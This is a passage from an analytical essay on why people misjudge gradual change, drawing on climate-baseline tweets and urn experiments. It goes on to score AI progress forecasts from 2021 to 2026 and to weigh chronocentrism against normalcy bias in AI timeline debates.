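Moore and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week mentioned the weather. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. In the coldest part of the year, weeks that were 3 °C colder than this average attracted extra comment. The extra comment disappeared in counties where the same week had been that cold for more than five years running. In hot, humid weather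 it faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues calculate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and mostly two to four.

People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted and no longer minded. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of repetition. People seem to have stopped finding the weather remarkable even though it still worsened their mood.

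Suppose that a place warms by 0.05 °C a year, and that people compare each year with the average of those two to eight years before. That average is centred five years back, so every year seems 0.25 °C warmer than normal, even the eightieth, when the place has warmed by 4 °C. People with this moving baseline would notice how fast the climate is changing but not how far it has changed. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline to climate projections with high emissions, they found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

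Slow economic growth is hard to notice for the same reason. At the rate Crafts estimated for the 1790s, British income per head rose less than 2% in five years.

Tweets are only a rough guide to what people believe. Someone who has stopped tweeting about mild winters may still know that winters used to be colder, and may have a strong opinion about why. Moore and colleagues also warn that their results concern average temperatures, and that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. Their evidence is therefore about gradual change, and we can infer little from it about how people respond to a fire or a tsunami, which happens too fast for the baseline to shift.

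### The end of history illusion

People may also underestimate future change because they think change has ended. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in *Science* that people expected their personalities, values and tastes to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the past ten. The gap appeared among both young and old people. The psychologists called it the end of history illusion because people seemed to think they had finally become themselves.

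One objection is that the older people may have recalled more change than there was, since memories of a past self are unreliable and people may like to think they have grown.

Another objection would hold even if everyone remembered perfectly. Suppose people rate their love of adventure from 1 to 7, and a woman now at 4 is equally likely to be at 3 or 5 in ten years. If she has to name one number, 4 is a sensible guess, and it implies no change. In ten years she will correctly report that she has changed by a point. Her forecast and her later report differ, but she has made no mistake, because she knew that she would change and didn't know in which direction.

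This objection also matters for judgments about history. For someone who thinks upheaval is likely but can't tell which way it will go, the best single forecast can be that things will stay the same. Researchers have to ask how wide a range of outcomes such a person considers possible to find out whether they underrate change. The people in the study were also forecasting changes in themselves, and someone who expects to keep the same tastes may still expect the world to be transformed.

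### Urns and eras

Massey and Wu told their subjects both the contents of the urns and the chance of a swap, but acknowledge that people outside the laboratory usually know neither. This affects how much people should be blamed for system neglect. Suppose the person who sees three blue balls and says 55% whichever urns they come from has not been told which urns are in use, and that 60/40 urns with a *q* of 2% and 90/10 urns with a *q* of 10% are equally likely. The right answer is then 60% every time, because the person always has the same information.

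Giving nearly the same answer for different urns is an error in the experiment because the correct figures are on the screen, but it may be the best anyone can do in real life. Historians can't say how often economies escape old limits, and nobody in 1790 could have looked up how much a new steam engine should count as evidence of such a change. Someone who reacts moderately to every sign of a turning point will overreact to most false signs and underreact to the real ones, but isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

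The likelihood ratio is also harder to define for an era than for an urn. Subjects know what each urn contains, so they know how likely it is to produce a blue ball. People who suspect that a new era has begun have to guess what it would look like, and the evidence may fit the old era equally well, as growing towns and productive farms did in eighteenth-century England.

In the experiments, the computer draws balls from an urn at random and shows every one, while news editors choose stories partly because they are surprising. If a newspaper reported only the blue balls, readers would see only signs of change whichever urn was in use, so each story would be almost no evidence that conditions had changed. The Dayton newspapers did the reverse when they left out a sign of change, the Wrights' flights.

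The experiments' payments also penalized both errors equally. Massey and Wu note that changing course is expensive for a business, which may justify waiting for more evidence, and that people with an interest in the old conditions may be slow to see that those conditions have ended. Schwinn, for example, had both reasons to hope that mountain bikes were a fad.

The laboratory finding most likely to carry over to real events is that people treat evidence as middling when its strength is hard to judge. This would make them overreact to the small, ambiguous signs that fill most years and underreact to rare, overwhelming ones, such as a skyscraper lurching. It could therefore produce both false alarms and missed disasters. Other features of real events could cause either overreaction or underreaction. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction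 in complex environments, and history is more complex than drawing balls from an urn in a laboratory. But people's sense of what is normal also shifts over time, which makes gradual change easy to miss even when the total change is enormous.

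## Forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Massey and Wu could calculate the right forecast for their urns, but nobody can do that for artificial intelligence. Since 2021, though, researchers have been asking people for numerical predictions with deadlines, and enough deadlines have passed to compare some of the predictions with what happened.

Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks in 2021 and checked the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 and described the outcome in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. It also surveys a panel of AI experts, whose forecasts for 2026 appear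 in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

Other forecasters expected more progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group scored the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment on programmers who expected AI to speed them up. *2025 in AI predictions* scores public statements about 2025.

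| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's paid forecasters | 2021 | Best score of 12.7% on MATH (competition mathematics) by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| The same | 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) by June 2022 | 67.5% |
| The same | 2021 | 70.4% on recognising images altered to fool the system, by June 2022 | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
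| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Programmers in METR's trial | 2025 | AI would speed up their work | Tasks took 19% longer |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading AI company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
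| Expert panel (median) | Late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming) in 2026 | At least 33% |

### Too low: mathematics and code

Steinhardt's forecasters competed for small prizes on the website Hypermind. In 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, and the forecasters expected that to nearly double within a year. They expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. On 30 June 2022, the day the one-year forecast came due, researchers reported that a language model named Minerva had scored 50.3%.

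A single question can mislead because its result may depend on the day it closes. By Steinhardt's account, Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. But the record reached 69.6% within another year, so the jump was not an isolated result.

The prizes came to about $20 a question for each forecaster, and the website limited how wide a range people could give, so Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and it had given only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had been even more pessimistic, and thinks most AI researchers were too. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because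 the problems were so far beyond any system.

A reader of his review pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who had looked up how scores usually move after a new benchmark comes out would have thought a jump of this size more likely, though one example isn't enough to tell how much more likely.

Forecasters did better after the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he found that he had slightly overestimated scores on MATH and underestimated those on MMLU. The forecasting site Metaculus did a little better than he did, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

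The superforecasters in the institute's tournament predicted AI progress less accurately than the AI experts did. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to four outcomes that happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. The outcomes were the scores that systems reached on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY, a reading test, and the olympiad gold. The same improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they amount to a single surprise, Bayes' rule gives a reader who at first trusted both groups equally odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which is far too strong because it treats the outcomes as independent.

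The superforecasters' error was partly about what AI could already do. In their first round of forecasts, their upper limit for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better because they had heard of Minerva, and that the superforecasters may have run short of time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round.

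The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than formulas that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Many of the questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

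The most recent miss comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard would be 14% in 2026 and would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than the percentages suggest because, as a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the 14% forecast for 2026 amounts to about two. Still, a system had reached in weeks the score the median expert expected after five years, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

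Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, one of AI research tasks and one of very hard mathematics, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low. Based on the explanations people gave, Epoch AI thinks some of them reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

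### Too high: *AI 2027* and its grades

The AI Futures Project converted each of the scenario's numbers for 2025 into a speed, where 1 meant that reality was moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 meant half as fast. The speed was about 0.65 when averaged over categories and 0.75 when averaged over the 15 individual predictions. But seven of those predictions concerned computing power, which the group considers less informative than what the systems can do.

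In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but actual scores rose 2.5 points. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than the scenario's leading company did, though its revenue was slightly ahead. The length of programming task that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as its published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. The lower figure is fairer to a reader who relied on the graph.

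*AI 2027* is also a scenario, which is not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the group, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor, was published with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It also discusses Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo, one of the boldest forecasters of AI, expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022, sooner than he expected. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't come.

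If everything kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely, because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

Overconfidence about AI is much older than this. The computer chess champion that Herbert Simon predicted arrived in 1997, about thirty years late. Among the forecasts for 2025, one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. None did. But in late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann Hypothesis. If his report is right, a forecast that looked foolish at its deadline was less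 than a year early, though it named the wrong company's model.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, compared programmers' expectations of AI with its measured effect on their work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

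Domenic, one of the sixteen, says the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The result covers only people who knew their projects well and were using the tools of early 2025.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable, because more and more programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. If AI made half of all programmers twice as fast and did nothing for the rest, and the first half stayed away, the experiment would find no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026), but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts claiming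 that the new study had found an 18% boost.

The trial also changed *AI 2027*'s grade. The AI Futures Project explains that, before the trial came out, it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Evidence for a larger effect included a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but self-reports had been wrong in METR's trial.

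### Two verdicts in November 2026

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer thought that AI progress was behind the scenario. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They warned that their hurried modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

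Few people had forecast this acceleration in AI R&D. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress down.

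The same month, Ramez Naam argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the tasks AI could reliably finish were much shorter than *AI 2027* had predicted, and that the gap had widened between June and October. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which METR had studied, because it had published less detail.

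OpenAI's figures give some support to each side. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. But they still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The two verdicts are compatible. METR's estimate relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines dozens of benchmarks, and Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong. AI could be improving twice as fast on such tasks while still failing at a typical morning's work. Which verdict matters more depends on whether the work AI can't yet do is what limits AI research, and readers couldn't see that part of METR's analysis.

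### What separates the two groups

People have both overestimated and underestimated AI's benchmark scores and its real-world effects. Forecasts were too low for MATH and the olympiad, but *AI 2027* was too high on SWE-bench Verified, and so was a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, whose respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 when it was 81%. METR's programmers overestimated AI's effect on their work, but the survey's respondents expected the AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually earned.

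People with inside knowledge didn't consistently make better forecasts either. AI experts beat superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but Steinhardt, whose own group had built MATH, expected less progress on it than his paid forecasters did. The programmers in METR's study were experts on the projects they worked on, but they expected AI to speed up their work and it slowed them down.

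The way the forecasts were collected explains more of the difference. Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whole groups for forecasts, including people who expected little progress. Musk and Simon volunteered theirs, and people who think next year will be much like this one seldom announce it. Public predictions about AI will therefore sound bolder than the average opinion, even if nobody is biased. METR's programmers are an exception, because METR asked them for forecasts and they were still too optimistic.

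The record fits Amara's law poorly. Under the law, forecasts for the next year should be too high, yet the one-year forecast for MATH was a quarter of the true figure, and results had passed the panel's forecast for 2026 before the year began. Simon and METR's programmers did overestimate AI, as the first half of the law predicts. The second half, that long-term forecasts are too low, is almost untested because the forecasts in the table looked ahead three years at most.

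### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of when a general AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but people can track how they change. In a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) from before August 2025, when the question had fewer forecasters, the median answer was October 2027. It was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, October 2027 again by October 2025, and August 2028 by late July 2026.

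A forecast date can move later even if the forecasters have not lost confidence. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, and it did not. Someone who learned nothing else should have ruled out the dates that had passed and raised the probabilities of the later ones in proportion. The new median would then be the date by which the forecasters had originally given a 62.5% chance, which falls between their old median of April 2027 and June 2030, the date by which they had given 75%. That points to roughly 2028, so the passage of time alone could explain the whole shift.

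The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also changed their method, because nobody could say how long a programming task AI must be able to finish before it could replace an engineer. In November, all of them thought that an AI better than the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

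The best-known long-range forecast of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power a human-level AI might need, using five guesses such as the power of a human brain, and how fast the available power was growing. This put the date around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she foresaw the AI boom but set the date about twenty years too late. That verdict is based on newer forecasts, since human-level AI hasn't arrived. In January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the year, and by March the one about the length of programming tasks already seemed clearly too cautious, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also looked wrong, until she found that the case was less clear than she had assumed.

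### Laboratory staff and everyone else

People who work at the AI companies expect general AI much sooner than panels of forecasters do. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release, so some of the gap between the panels and the companies may come from old information, and some from different ideas of what counts as general AI.

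Company staff also see models that outsiders don't. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, argues that the recent acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. But staff have a financial and reputational stake in the answer, and few of their predictions can be checked yet. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This is weak evidence of foresight, because OpenAI set the target and judged the result itself, and its standard allowed for people directing the work.

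At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was six to twelve months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The twelve months end in January 2027. His forecast looks unlikely to come true by then, at least at OpenAI, where October figures showed that agents wrote working code for running the company's models without help only 25% of the time.

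### How much the record can show

The scored questions are few, and they overlap. Most of the large underestimates concern language models in the years when they improved fastest. These errors aren't independent, and neither were those for Meng and colleagues' six energy technologies. A single mistake about language models in 2021 could make a forecaster wrong on ten benchmarks.

The benchmarks are also not a fair sample of what AI might do. Researchers tend to write tests for abilities they think systems could soon acquire, and companies then work on whatever the tests measure. Forecasts about tasks that nobody expected to be automated, and still haven't been, would probably have been more accurate, but hardly anyone collected them. The image test in the table is a small example, because progress on it was slower than forecast.

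When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the next batch comes due in 2030. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

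## Do the opposite biases cancel out in judgments about AI?

Long-range forecasts of AI haven't been tested yet, so arguments about them often turn into arguments about bias. People who expect little from AI accuse the others of exaggerating the importance of their own time, and people who expect a lot accuse the others of normalcy bias. Even if both biases are real and pull in opposite directions, they don't necessarily cancel and leave opinion roughly right.

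### Discounting claims about the present

MacAskill gets his low prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should at first reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else should put the chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, MacAskill puts the chance of being among the most influential people ever at one in 100 million.

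MacAskill's other argument does not depend on that prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, considered slavery natural, and knew almost nothing about the dangers facing humanity. He thinks such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Our descendants will probably also know better than we do, and money invested for them at a real return of 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years.

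MacAskill also accepts that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be brief, and people are likely to invent the most dangerous technologies during it. He considers this the best argument against his own view, but thinks it shows only that the most influential people may live in the next few thousand years, not that they are alive now.

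Mogensen disputes how MacAskill handles uncertainty about the size of the future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, each has a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people still to come. The overall chance is then at least one in 77,000, however large the future might otherwise be. That is about 1,300 times MacAskill's figure, and it reduces the likelihood ratio needed to raise the probability to one in ten from 10 million to about 8,600. But the 10% is an alarming claim about the present, and MacAskill would want to know its basis.

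### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, worries about the opposite mistake. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

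Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear one because they know everyone else has heard it too. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for AI, because people can always reply to an impressive result that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what people learned was that chess was easier than it had looked.

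If he is right, the lack of agreement that general AI is near is poor evidence that it is far away. It isn't evidence that general AI is near either, and Yudkowsky says that people who predict fifty years are sometimes correct. He argues that there is no reason to delay preparing. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers spotted aliens who would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.

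Yudkowsky also doubts that confident long-range forecasts rest on much thought. He asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they estimated a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked the same question about every task, and they estimated a 50% chance within 44 years.

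One of his readers suggested that the first group had already estimated dates for individual occupations and so felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations." Whatever the cause, it is hard to call a forecast biased in either direction when rewording the question moves it by 77 years.

Another reader found a weakness in the historical part of the argument, which relies on Wilbur Wright and Fermi expecting little just before they succeeded. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, even a perfect forecaster's last estimate before one will look badly wrong. Such stories support Yudkowsky's claim that people close to a breakthrough may not know it, but they don't show that those people reasoned badly.

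### "This seems overblown"

In *Something big is happening in AI*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) compared the present with February 2020, early in the Covid-19 outbreak, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He wrote that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. According to Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, people read the essay more than 70 million times.

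His evidence came mostly from his own work. He would describe an app, leave the computer for four hours and come back to a finished product better than he could have made himself. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office jobs to have the same experience soon. He thought AI capable of massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to spread. He told readers that if AI "kind of works" at a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months.

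That rule has not held for OpenAI's research agents, which improved quickly in 2026 but still failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own productivity, so Shumer's account of his is also weak evidence, though he was using much newer tools than they were.

The essay's critics mostly accepted that AI was improving. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone irresponsible. Pavón objected to the comparison with Covid, because a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, while AI has to get past procurement, regulation, liability and organisational inertia. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalled that people in the technology industry had understood in February 2020 how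 fast a virus could spread.

The comparison also leaves out warnings that seemed overblown and turned out to be, such as those about swine flu in 1976. Disbelief comes before both real disasters and false alarms, so it is weak evidence of which is coming. Some of Shumer's advice is still sensible. Building up savings and spending an hour a day trying out AI have little downside, so they can be worth doing even if massive disruption is unlikely.

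### How high the burden of proof is

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how strong an argument for transformative AI needs to be. He put the chance of AI that can automate nearly all the work of science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Such forecasts had at first seemed too wild to him, and he looked for a prior that would justify that reaction.

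Only one century can be the most important. One candidate for the prior probability that it is this one is therefore 1 divided by the total number of centuries. That total is between 1,000 and 100,000 if humanity's future is as long as its past, and tens of millions if civilisation lasts billions of years. Karnofsky replies that we live very early in such a long future. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which this happens. He gives this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important. Getting there from 1 in 1,000 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430, which he admits is still a burden of proof.

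The burden is much lower for the claim that AI will automate research. Karnofsky uses an Open Philanthropy report that estimated the chance of general AI while knowing almost nothing about AI except how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not succeeded. The idea resembles Laplace's rule for outbreaks. People had been trying for 65 years by 2021, and a crude version of the rule gives them an 18.5% chance of success in the next 15. If they had been failing for 10,000 years, the chance would be about 0.15%. The report's more careful methods gave these best guesses:

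| By | Report's estimate, without details of AI | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About two-thirds | About 8 |

A likelihood ratio of 7 is modest, roughly twice what MacAskill allows for one barely significant randomised trial. The comparison isn't exact, because the report's estimate was for general AI, and Karnofsky's version might be easier to build. Karnofsky also discloses that the report came from his own organisation.

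Karnofsky disputes the claim that enthusiasts have always said AI was just around the corner. He cites another Open Philanthropy review, which found that most of the overly optimistic forecasts of human-level AI date from 1956 to 1973, and that few experts made such forecasts for some time afterwards.

The objection from economic growth is harder to answer. Extrapolating the acceleration of the past several thousand years implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but the growth rate has been steady for the last 200 years, and readers pointed out that it had slowed since the 1960s even as the world economy kept doubling. Karnofsky treats the extrapolation only as a reason not to rule out an explosion. Readers also complained that he conflated two claims, since AI could transform this century without making it the most important one ever. MacAskill's argument is strong against the claim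 that this century is the most important, but it has little bearing on whether AI will transform it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect AI to upend the economy within a few years, and they reach this view without accusing anyone of bias. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, potentially superintelligent and beyond human control.

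Their argument is about how technologies spread. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters. A new model can appear in months, but firms then need time to build something useful with it, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. Greenstein made the same point about MP3 files and dental software.

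In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI was normal in its effect on jobs but not in its danger. Kapoor and Narayanan report in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that he found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought AI was unusually dangerous because it develops abilities that its makers did not foresee.

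Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never based their view of the dangers on slow adoption, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. The danger therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They want governments to invest in defences instead of restricting what companies may release, partly because such restrictions take useful tools away from everyone.

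*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. The Industrial Revolution supports this criticism, since it was also gradual but still ended the limits that Smith and Ricardo described. Another critique, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate much of what workers do, which most people would find highly abnormal.

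Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call their thesis a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Their real disagreement with forecasters like the AI Futures Project is over a sudden leap to superintelligence, which they reject. Someone could accept their view of slower change and still think, as Karnofsky does, that AI will probably transform the world this century.

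### When two biases cancel

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will transform the world by some date. Suppose also that chronocentrism triples the odds and normalcy bias cuts them to a third.

| Who has which bias | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither bias | 20% |
| Chronocentrism only | 43% |
| Normalcy bias only | 7.7% |
| Both, in the same person | 20% |
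| Both, but the person corrects only for chronocentrism | 7.7% |
| Both, but the person corrects only for normalcy bias | 43% |
| Half the population has each | 25% on average |

When both biases act equally on one person, they cancel, and the person gets the right answer without knowing why. Learning about only one of the biases can then make that person's estimate worse. For example, someone whose estimate of 20% is correct might read an essay on chronocentrism and cut the odds to a third to correct for it, which lowers the estimate to 7.7%.

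When the biases act on different people, the average estimate looks tolerable but nobody is right. This matters because people act on their own estimates. The half who say 7.7% will skip a precaution that is worth taking at any probability above 10%, though everyone should take it. The half who say 43% will take one that is worth taking only above 30%, though nobody should.

Cancelling therefore requires both biases to affect the same person, on the same question and by the same amount. If chronocentrism triples the odds but normalcy bias only halves them, the person ends up at 27%. Errors about different questions can't cancel. Someone might expect AI to replace most office workers within two years, which is too soon on Kapoor and Narayanan's account, and also ignore the risk that criminals will use it to hack hospitals. Overestimating the speed of job losses doesn't correct their underestimate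 of the hacking risk.

In the laboratory, system neglect leads the same person to overreact in some conditions and underreact in others, so the two errors affect different judgments and don't cancel out. Likewise, officials overrated some diplomatic cables and missed others, and each of those judgments would still have been wrong even if the two errors had been equally common.

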